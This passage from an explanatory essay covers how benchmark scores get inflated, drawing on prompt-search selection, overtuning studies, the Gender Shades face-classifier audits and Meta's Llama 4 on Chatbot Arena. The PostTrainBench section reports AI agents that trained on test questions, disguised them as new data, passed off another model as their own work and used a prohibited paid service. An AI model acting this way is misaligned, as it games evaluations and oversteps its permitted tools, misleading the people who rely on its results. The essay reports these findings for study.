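These figures make the winner's score look much worse than it is. The reference is the average result of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 splits of the same scores, so SIREN was almost bound to come close to it. Few companies do what the rule describes, either. With τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a company that deploys its best prompt should expect to beat that average.

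The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap reflects this difference between reporting rules. They also used fresh data to compare each method's estimate with the quantity it was meant to estimate. The winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24, and both were right about tuning in 165 of the 176 cases. Most of the 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore isn't test-set gain. However, the programs in this experiment had built their shortlists on other questions, and only the final choice reused the scoring pool. A developer lacks that protection if its program searches on the same questions it reports, as the billing company's would.

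### Overtuning

An inflated score does the product no harm if the winner is still the best variant available. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, asked how often a search gives up a better variant for a worse one, which they call overtuning. At every point in a search, one variant leads on validation score. Each new leader has a better validation score than the last, but it may make more errors on unseen data. They define

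overtuning = (current leader's error on unseen data) − (lowest such error of any leader so far)

and divide it by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first variant. Suppose the first variant gets 30% of new cases wrong, a later leader 24%, and the final leader 25.5%. Overtuning is 1.5 points and relative overtuning is 0.25, because the search lost a quarter of the six points it had gained. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the starting point.

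Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning records. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of runs and above 1 in about 10%. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which tuning had improved results on unseen data by less than a tenth of a percentage point or its equivalent, because the ratio becomes unstable when the improvement is that small. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their runs.

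In one carefully controlled collection of 14,400 runs, increasing the dataset from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Scoring each variant on many different splits of the data instead of one cut the odds by more than a third. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

The same records partly test the Delft researchers' expectation. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next settings, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when it did. One of the two Bayesian programs also found settings that did better on unseen data. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues in which Bayesian optimisation left a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search but had slightly better test scores. A search that learns from earlier scores can therefore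 inflate the published score more and still produce a better model. The evidence comes mostly from conventional models trained on tables of data, so the rates may differ for prompts.

### AI agents that train models

An AI agent, a language model that can run software and work through a long task by itself, can go further than a prompt search and retrain the model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task. Each agent received the name of one benchmark and a small base model, which had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The agent had ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, to raise the model's score as much as it could. It had internet access but no starter code or training data. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the scoring code and substituting another model.

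*PostTrainBench* paired four base models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and writing correct commands for other software (BFCL). The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original base models and 51.1% for the versions their own developers had tuned. In a later version of the paper, for the 2026 ICML conference, the best agent scored 27.9%.

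Much of the agents' gain may have come from better-formatted answers. When the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without further training, a gain about two thirds as large as the best agent's. Base models often know an answer but present it in the wrong form, and Rank and colleagues expect that teaching them to follow instructions and format answers could raise the score to around 30%. Teaching a model to follow instructions helps real users, but it's a much smaller achievement than teaching it science.

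The agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version, and another small model reached 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. Google had trained a general assistant, whereas the agent had prepared Gemma for a single test. A third win, 33% to 31% on 448 science questions, is too small to distinguish from chance.

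Agents also broke the rules. An AI judge checked each run's code and data, and a flagged run received the untrained model's score. In one group of newly tested agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs. Some agents trained directly on the test questions or disguised them as new examples. One submitted the developer's tuned model as its own work, and another used a paid service that its instructions prohibited. The judge can miss violations or flag runs wrongly, so the true count may be higher or lower.

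Rank and colleagues also count as contamination a subtler case in which an agent looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. The billing company's engineer did much the same with the refund questions as part of ordinary debugging.

AI agents that post-train models don't yet try many variants, because each one requires a training run. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, which averaged 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations each. Only 2.1% of steps from one training run to the next changed the overall strategy. The rest adjusted details such as the learning rate or the data format.

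With so few attempts, selection luck can explain little of a rise from 7.5% to 23.2%, but it can affect close rankings. The AIME 2025 mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own tuning had gained less. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that AIME carries 24.5% of the weight in version 1.2, which dropped BFCL. One lucky AIME answer therefore raises a single base model's overall score by 0.8 points.

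Lim and colleagues also compared Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran both under identical conditions, in the same agent software, three times on each of three benchmarks. Opus averaged 33.3% and GLM-5.2 32.5%. Opus was 15 points ahead on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and GLM-5.2 was 12.5 points ahead on the coding benchmark HumanEval, with run-to-run standard deviations of 7 to 10 points. Weighting the benchmarks differently could reverse their order, so a narrow lead on a leaderboard of this kind is weak evidence that one agent is better at the job. Lim and colleagues had also tried newer Claude models in preliminary runs, but these either gave highly variable results or contaminated their training data.

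### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

*PostTrainBench*, a guide to the results by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the final score reflects "broad post-training competence" because it averages over several models and benchmarks. That is a reasonable claim about the agents, but not about the models they produce, each of which was trained for one benchmark and scored only on that benchmark. Rank and colleagues describe a model trained for ten hours on BFCL as more specialised and less general.

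The nearest test of such models on other tasks comes from a different experiment, in which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*Athanor*, 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours and 32 GPUs to turn one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a generalist. The agents could see scores on six tasks but didn't know about a second suite, which tested the same six abilities with different material, such as later mathematics contests and newer programming problems.

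The agents raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3 on the visible suite and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden one. The version tuned by Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, scored 66.5 and 47.9. The hidden suite was harder for both models, but the difference between them was within the margin of error on each suite. If the agents had merely fitted their model to the visible tasks, it should have fallen well behind Alibaba's on the hidden ones.

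Zhou and colleagues could also use the agents' own records to measure some of the luck in the scores. The agents had rescored 23 of their best candidates on the same questions. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Across all 23, the first score was higher by an average of 0.4 points. This difference captures only the randomness in a model's answers, since the questions didn't change, but it is far smaller than a gain of 51 points.

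The transfer was narrower than it appears from the averages. The agents' model did especially well at a simulated household game after training on recorded solutions to it, and the hidden suite included other types of task from the same game. With the game excluded from the scores, and under the shorter answer limits that applied during the campaign, the agents' model trailed Alibaba's by 3.7 points on the visible suite and 4.2 on the hidden one. Neither suite involved people using the model for their own work.

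Other automated methods have transferred less well. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that the prompt optimiser GEPA produced strong gains on a first set of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, but that transfer was weak or negative when new tasks were added. Tuning can also tie a system to one model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had AI models tune the prompts and software around a particular model, then tested the tuned prompts and software with other models. In 24 of 356 such evaluations, the score was zero because the new model's interface rejected the requests. A company that replaces the model in its product would have to retest the tuned prompt.

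### Scores that rise without any change to the model

Sometimes a developer can raise a score just by relaxing the test conditions. hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, notes on a session by two members of the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that multiplying the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2 by five raised the score from 46.3% to 60.97%. The speakers offered this as advice on repairing a faulty evaluation, and a limit that cuts a model off mid-reasoning can hide what it can do.

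Evaluation settings can also reverse a ranking. Zhou and colleagues scored four versions of Qwen3-4B twice on their visible suite. The second time, they allowed longer answers and used the same random-sampling setting for every model.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Score with shorter limits | Score with longer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruct version | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| The agents' version | 66.1 | 67.3 |
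| Alibaba's hybrid reasoning version | 58.4 | 73.3 |
| Alibaba's "thinking" version | 56.8 | 80.5 |

The order reversed completely. Alibaba's two reasoning versions write out long chains of thought before answering, so they often ran out of space under the shorter limits. On the household game, the "thinking" version's score rose from 0 to 93.1 when the limit for each move rose from 256 to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

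Longer limits, like the billing company's date instruction, would also raise the score on a fresh test set. Whether the rise is a real gain depends on the limits in the product. If the billing company lets its assistant think five times as long in the test but still cuts it off after ten seconds with customers, the whole increase is benchmark-specific. If the company extends both limits, customers may get better answers, but they will wait longer and the company will pay more for each answer.

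## Face classifiers re-tuned after a public audit

In February 2018 two researchers published error rates for face-analysis products sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. By the end of June all three companies had released new versions. In August researchers tested those versions on the same photographs, providing an outside check on the improvements the companies announced.

### The Gender Shades audit

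The products were gender classifiers, programs that label the face in a photograph as male or female. Face recognition is a different task, which involves deciding whether two photographs show the same person or searching for one person among many.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing test sets for face software. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one and 7.4% in the other, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score above 90%. The researchers then built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), whose parliaments had many women and whose populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point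 Fitzpatrick skin-type scale, with types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. The four groups, defined by sex and skin type, each made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

In April and May 2017 they sent the portraits to three online services: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Megvii's Face++.

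| Portraits given the wrong sex, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These differences were hard to see in the overall accuracies, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. According to the MIT Media Lab, two of the services had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, close to that of random guessing, for women of type VI, the darkest skin type.

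The African portraits tended to be less sharp than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and all of the errors Microsoft's classifier made on these portraits were on darker-skinned women. The whole set was also easy by design, since official portraits are posed and well lit. The researchers expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

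### What the companies changed and published

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed. IBM released a new version 66 days later but had started work earlier. In a statement quoted by Quartz, IBM described nine months of development on a service with different training data and "different recognition capabilities". Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told the MIT Media Lab that the new model used half a million images and that the company had addressed the questions Buolamwini raised, "including her benchmark".

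IBM reported that the new service misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women and called this "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy". The error rate had fallen about tenfold, from 34.7%, while accuracy had risen from about 65% to 96.5%.

That figure came from a similarly mixed set of images that IBM had based on the audit's set. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) describes a matching IBM set, which may be the same one, with 1,204 portraits of parliamentarians from the same six countries as the audit's. The original set's terms of use kept IBM's researchers from working with it directly, so they gathered the portraits themselves in January 2018 and labelled them as dark-skinned or light-skinned. Many of the same politicians probably appear in both sets, so IBM's is not a fresh test set.

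By June IBM had broadened the claim. Announcing new face datasets, it reported a "nearly ten-fold decrease in error-rate for facial analysis" (IBM, 2018), although the tenfold figure in its February statement applied to one group of people and one task.

Microsoft released its update that same month and said it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark datasets, collected new data focused on skin tone, sex and age, and made the classifier more precise. It reported that error rates had fallen by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for all women. The announcement gave only these ratios and did not identify the images used to measure them. A twentyfold improvement could mean a fall from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%, so customers could not work out how many errors to expect.

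Megvii released a new version of Face++ a day after Microsoft's. It had not replied to the researchers, nor immediately to Quartz.

### The re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the original parliamentary portraits on 21 August 2018. As before, they accepted whichever label a service scored as more likely, and left out any face that a service failed to detect. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered: Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first audit.

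| Error rate on the parliamentary portraits | Everyone, May 2017 | Everyone, August 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

All three re-tuned products had improved, mostly on the group they had been least accurate for. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by a factor of about 14, roughly in line with its announcement. IBM's had only halved, and was nearly five times the 3.5% IBM had published.

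Raji and Buolamwini traced IBM's lower figure to a scoring rule that counted only the faces on which its classifier was more than 99% confident. Such a rule can be sensible in a product that passes doubtful cases to a person, but a customer who used whatever label the service returned would have seen the higher error rate. Other differences may also have contributed. When Muthukumar and colleagues ran the August 2018 service on IBM's own set without the threshold, it misclassified 17.5% of darker-skinned women, almost the same as in the re-audit. They also found that the classifier was very confident about nearly all of these women, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that a confidence threshold would have removed fewer of the errors than one might expect.

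Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 19 points and that of Megvii's Face++ by 30, which is too much for lucky selection to explain. The set contains about 271 darker-skinned women, so the standard error of Microsoft's original 20.8% error rate is about 2.5 points. Picking the best of 100 equally good variants on those portraits would lower the error rate by about 6 points on average, even if the variants' errors were independent.

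Training on the portraits could produce a fall that large, since models trained on test examples in the Delft experiment got near-perfect scores. It is unclear who had the set. *Gender Shades* directed readers to a website for downloading it, but Raji and Buolamwini wrote that it had not been shared publicly or with any company before the re-audit. However, the portraits came from public websites, and *Gender Shades* explained how to rebuild the collection. Raji and Buolamwini suggested that the improved products might have overfitted to it, and proposed testing them on a separate balanced set. IBM's product, at least, had clearly not memorised the portraits, since it still got 17% of the darker-skinned women wrong.

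The results for Amazon and Kairos resemble those of the three audited companies in 2017, which suggests that being named in public prompted those three companies to make repairs faster. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. Biometric Update reported that the re-audit had not used Amazon's latest version, and that Kairos said it had released a new algorithm in October 2018, after the test.

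### New photographs and a second task

*Saving Face* (2020) reports the closest thing to a fresh test, which was run in October 2019. Raji, Gebru and colleagues assembled 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier public audit had covered. They asked each service to identify sex and estimate age, and accepted any age within eight years. The gaps in the table are between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

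| Service | Accuracy on sex | Gap between groups, in points | Accuracy on age | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74.1% | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 99.8% | 0.5 | 58.4% | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 86.0% | 19.1 | 55.2% | 11.2 |

Microsoft's classifier got the sex wrong in one photograph out of 1,600. If its earlier improvement had come only from memorising the parliamentarians' faces, it should have done much worse on film stars. Clarifai's 19-point gap, similar to those in the first audit, shows that the photographs weren't easy for every product. Amazon's near-perfect score also suggests that its classifier improved a lot after the re-audit, although the two tests used different photographs.

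This evidence is good but incomplete. The celebrity photographs came from a public collection that, as Raji and colleagues point out, a company could have included in its training data. Celebrity faces are common in such data anyway. The set also had only 20 darker-skinned women, and twenty photographs of one person are much less informative than photographs of twenty people. Above all, the researchers tested only the versions on sale in 2019. Without the 2017 versions' results on the celebrity photographs, nobody can calculate how much of the gain on the parliamentary portraits carried over to them.

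The results for age were very different. Microsoft's accuracy was 29.5 points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women. Amazon's was 29.1 points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested publicly.

The age results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The groups in the celebrity set differed in age, with lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and darker-skinned men 41. An age estimator that was weaker for some ages would therefore have produced gaps between groups even if it treated people of the same age alike. The researchers also had no age results from before the first audit, so the gaps might have been even wider in 2017.

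### Face recognition

Much of the public concern was about police use, which usually means face recognition. Microsoft announced an update to its "facial recognition technology", but the component it had improved was the gender classifier. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats face recognition and gender classification as separate lines of research, and a better result on one is not evidence about the other.

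In 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, where a program checks whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The rates were often highest for African American women. These disparities were therefore widespread in face recognition after the companies had repaired their gender classifiers. NIST did not compare products from before and after the audit, so its tests don't show whether those repairs affected recognition.

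The same remedy may also not work for both tasks. IBM and Microsoft both emphasised more varied training data. But Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that a modern face recognition model remained less accurate for women even when they trained it from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with as many images of women as of men. The software tended to score photographs of two different women as more similar than photographs of two different men, and two photographs of the same woman as less similar than two of the same man. The gap remained when the researchers used only neutral expressions, only level head positions, or only faces with uncovered foreheads.

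### Whether the repair helped anyone in use

The improvement was probably real for a customer who wanted sex labels for clear, front-facing portraits. The evidence is strongest for Microsoft's product, whose error rate fell steeply on the parliamentary portraits and was close to zero on a different set of people. IBM's product also improved, though by much less than the company said. Face++ did well in the re-audit, but the celebrity test did not include it. Raji and Buolamwini also found that every audited product made fewer errors overall, which suggests that helping darker-skinned women did not require sacrificing accuracy for others.

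The case for a narrower repair rests partly on the fact that the causes of the errors were poorly understood. Muthukumar and colleagues digitally lightened the skin of 212 darker-skinned women in IBM's set, but this corrected the classifier's answer for only 5 or 9 of them, depending on the method. Hair length made more difference, with the classifier correctly identifying 92% of those with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. Yet when the researchers trained other classifiers on faces with the hair cropped out, the gap persisted. They concluded that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks were more likely causes, and found that lip and eye makeup made the network they examined much more likely to classify a face as a woman's. A test set balanced by skin colour can therefore still miss the features that a classifier relies on. Official portraits probably show more groomed hair and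 makeup than a shop's security camera would record, so a classifier might do well on portraits and badly on security footage.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the 2017 and 2018 versions on a fresh test set and on a real-world sample. The fresh test set would need portraits of people who appear in neither the audit nor the training data. The real-world sample would need photographs from customers' cameras and apps, including blurred, badly lit and partly hidden faces, and the people pictured would say whether the label was right. It would also include people the audits left out. Raji and colleagues cite transgender Uber drivers whom face software had locked out of their accounts, a failure that a test with two categories based on appearance cannot measure.

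None of the audits or company announcements described here includes either comparison. Later work went beyond ordinary photographs; *Two-Face* (2021), for example, is an adversarial audit that tested commercial face systems on deliberately difficult inputs. But finding weaknesses in a later version doesn't show what re-tuning changed in 2018. Auditors can test a publicly available service on their own, but they need the company's cooperation to get evidence from its use. Amsterdam was in a better position with its welfare-fraud model because the city corrected the model for fairness between groups itself and could then pilot it on its own cases.

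IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019 and left the market in 2020, so only IBM could then run the old and new versions of its classifier side by side. Kairos also restricted outside access by putting its service behind an expensive paywall.

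## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, gets its scores directly from users, whereas the face audits had no evidence from the companies' customers. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors write new requests every day, so a company can't simply train a model on a fixed list of answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. By 2025 AI companies were advertising their places on its leaderboard.

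### From votes to ratings

A plain win percentage would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a rating R. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has a rating of 1417 and B has 1317. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. With a lead of only 10 points, it would be about 51%.

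Chatbot Arena's operators calculate the ratings with a logistic regression, which finds the set of ratings that best predicts all the recorded votes (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). A win over a strong model raises a rating more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared without facing each other if they have opponents in common. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. To compare scores from different months, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and measures the others against it.

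### Two versions of Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The downloadable version of Maverick was different from the one on Chatbot Arena. Meta's fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Testers had already noticed that the two versions behaved differently.

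Within days LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the model's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

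A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to online services that had not yet set the models up properly. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

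LMArena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The fall from second place may exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly equal scores. The Decoder pointed out that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* is more favourable to the released model, ranking it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index of general capability.

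Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The published score was useless to a developer choosing a model, whatever its cause. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on," the programmer Simon Willison told The Verge. It is less clear what Meta's tuning achieved. Strangers with new requests had voted for the experimental version, so other voters with other requests would probably have favoured it too. If the chattier version also helped people more, most of its advantage was real; otherwise, most of it was specific to the benchmark. Neither Meta nor LMArena published any evidence on whether it helped people more.

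### Publishing the best of many private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that the experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tried. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. They analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers.

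The Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image understanding. Some attributions may be wrong, since models' answers about who made them aren't always correct, and the period coincided with a large Meta launch. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

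Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects both parts of that description. LMArena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Anonymous testing was no secret, since Willison (2024) quoted a passage of the policy about it in April 2024. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several variants, so outsiders may well not have known this.

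The researchers mainly objected that a company could keep the best score and withdraw the rest. This inflates the published score for the same reason as picking the best of the billing company's 30 variants. They simulated families of variants with an average rating of 1200. The body of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10. If the scores follow a normal curve, the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65.

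LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The estimates differ so much partly because the simulated variants could differ in true strength as well as luck, while LMArena estimated the effect of luck alone. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average. With 27 variants, the excess would be about 13 points, a lead that corresponds to winning 52% of votes.

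Even a small difference in score can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. In March 2025, Cohere researchers submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four models in between. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

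LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each interval extended about 20 points either way and the copies' scores differed by 17. But a company could benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher score, which here would have placed it ahead of four more rivals than the lower score.

Votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the Arena can reduce the effect of luck in a way that a fixed test set can't. If the winner's first 3,000 votes overrate it by 13 points, another 3,000 roughly halve the error. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from pleasing voters. LMArena argued that any larger boost must reflect a substantially better model. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true if voters prefer the most useful models.

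In its first reply, LMArena said that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this reply disappointing because it did not address the selection problem. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the score of each.

### Access to votes and training on them

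Companies also get data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, had received 8.9%. LMArena objected to the 8.9% figure, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's contests. Most of the difference comes from LMArena counting both kinds of open model together, since the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

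The site showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from the startup Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Developers can also collect more data by testing private variants. When the Cohere researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

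Old Arena prompts are useful because some of them are submitted again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers fine-tuned one small base model three times, varying only the proportion of examples that came from the Arena. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers.

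| Training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. The experiment shows that training on Arena data prepares a model for Arena-like prompts, but MMLU is a poor test of whether the gain would help users. Practice at answering people's requests could make a model a better assistant without teaching it more facts. To tell whether the gain was specific to the benchmark, the researchers would have needed to test the same three models on some other kind of work for users.

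LMArena objected that the experiment can't show whether a model would gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has a fixed list of questions and no human voters. The researchers used ArenaHard because its scores had a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation was measured on other models and might be weaker for a model trained heavily on the same kind of prompt.

The researchers also found that the operators had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models while listing only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings when the mix of requests changes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers withdrew one model just before the second kind became common, and the order of all four changed. The withdrawn model kept a rating based mainly on the old tasks, and its old results still affected the other models' ratings. Between 88 and 89%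 of open models were retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every variant's score permanently, cap the number of private variants (they suggested three at a time), retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions, show models more evenly, and list every retired model. The operators adopted some of these changes.

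In its policy of 27 May, LMArena (2025) explicitly allowed companies to test multiple variants. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all votes behind the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators improved the weighting that corrects for some models appearing in more contests than others in July that year. In September they extended the warning label, now "preliminary", to every model that a company had tested anonymously before release.

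Private testing continues in 2026. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a company submit several unreleased model variants, each under its own code name. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the company withdraws it. After testing, Arena shares the results privately and removes the variant. It also gives companies conversation data to help them improve their models. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish the discarded scores, so the footnote that Willison wanted is still missing.

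Arena's rules are stricter about which model gets the published score. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The experimental Maverick could not have stayed on the leaderboard under this rule.

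### What a vote leaves out

Measuring real-world performance requires judging answers by the outcome that matters. Arena visitors write their own requests and choose the better answer, but they usually vote before they know the outcome. Suppose a customer asks two billing assistants about a refund after moving house. One gives the correct rule in a single dry sentence, and the other gives a warm, detailed and wrong explanation. The customer doesn't know the rule and may well vote for the second. Collecting more votes would make the rating more precise without correcting that mistake. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it had tuned partly on users' approval.

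The prompts on Chatbot Arena may also differ from those a company would use in its work. Singh and colleagues note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and that its visitors skewed towards developers. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

Style is the part of this problem that the operators have studied most. In August 2024 Li and colleagues added differences in style to the regression:

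P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

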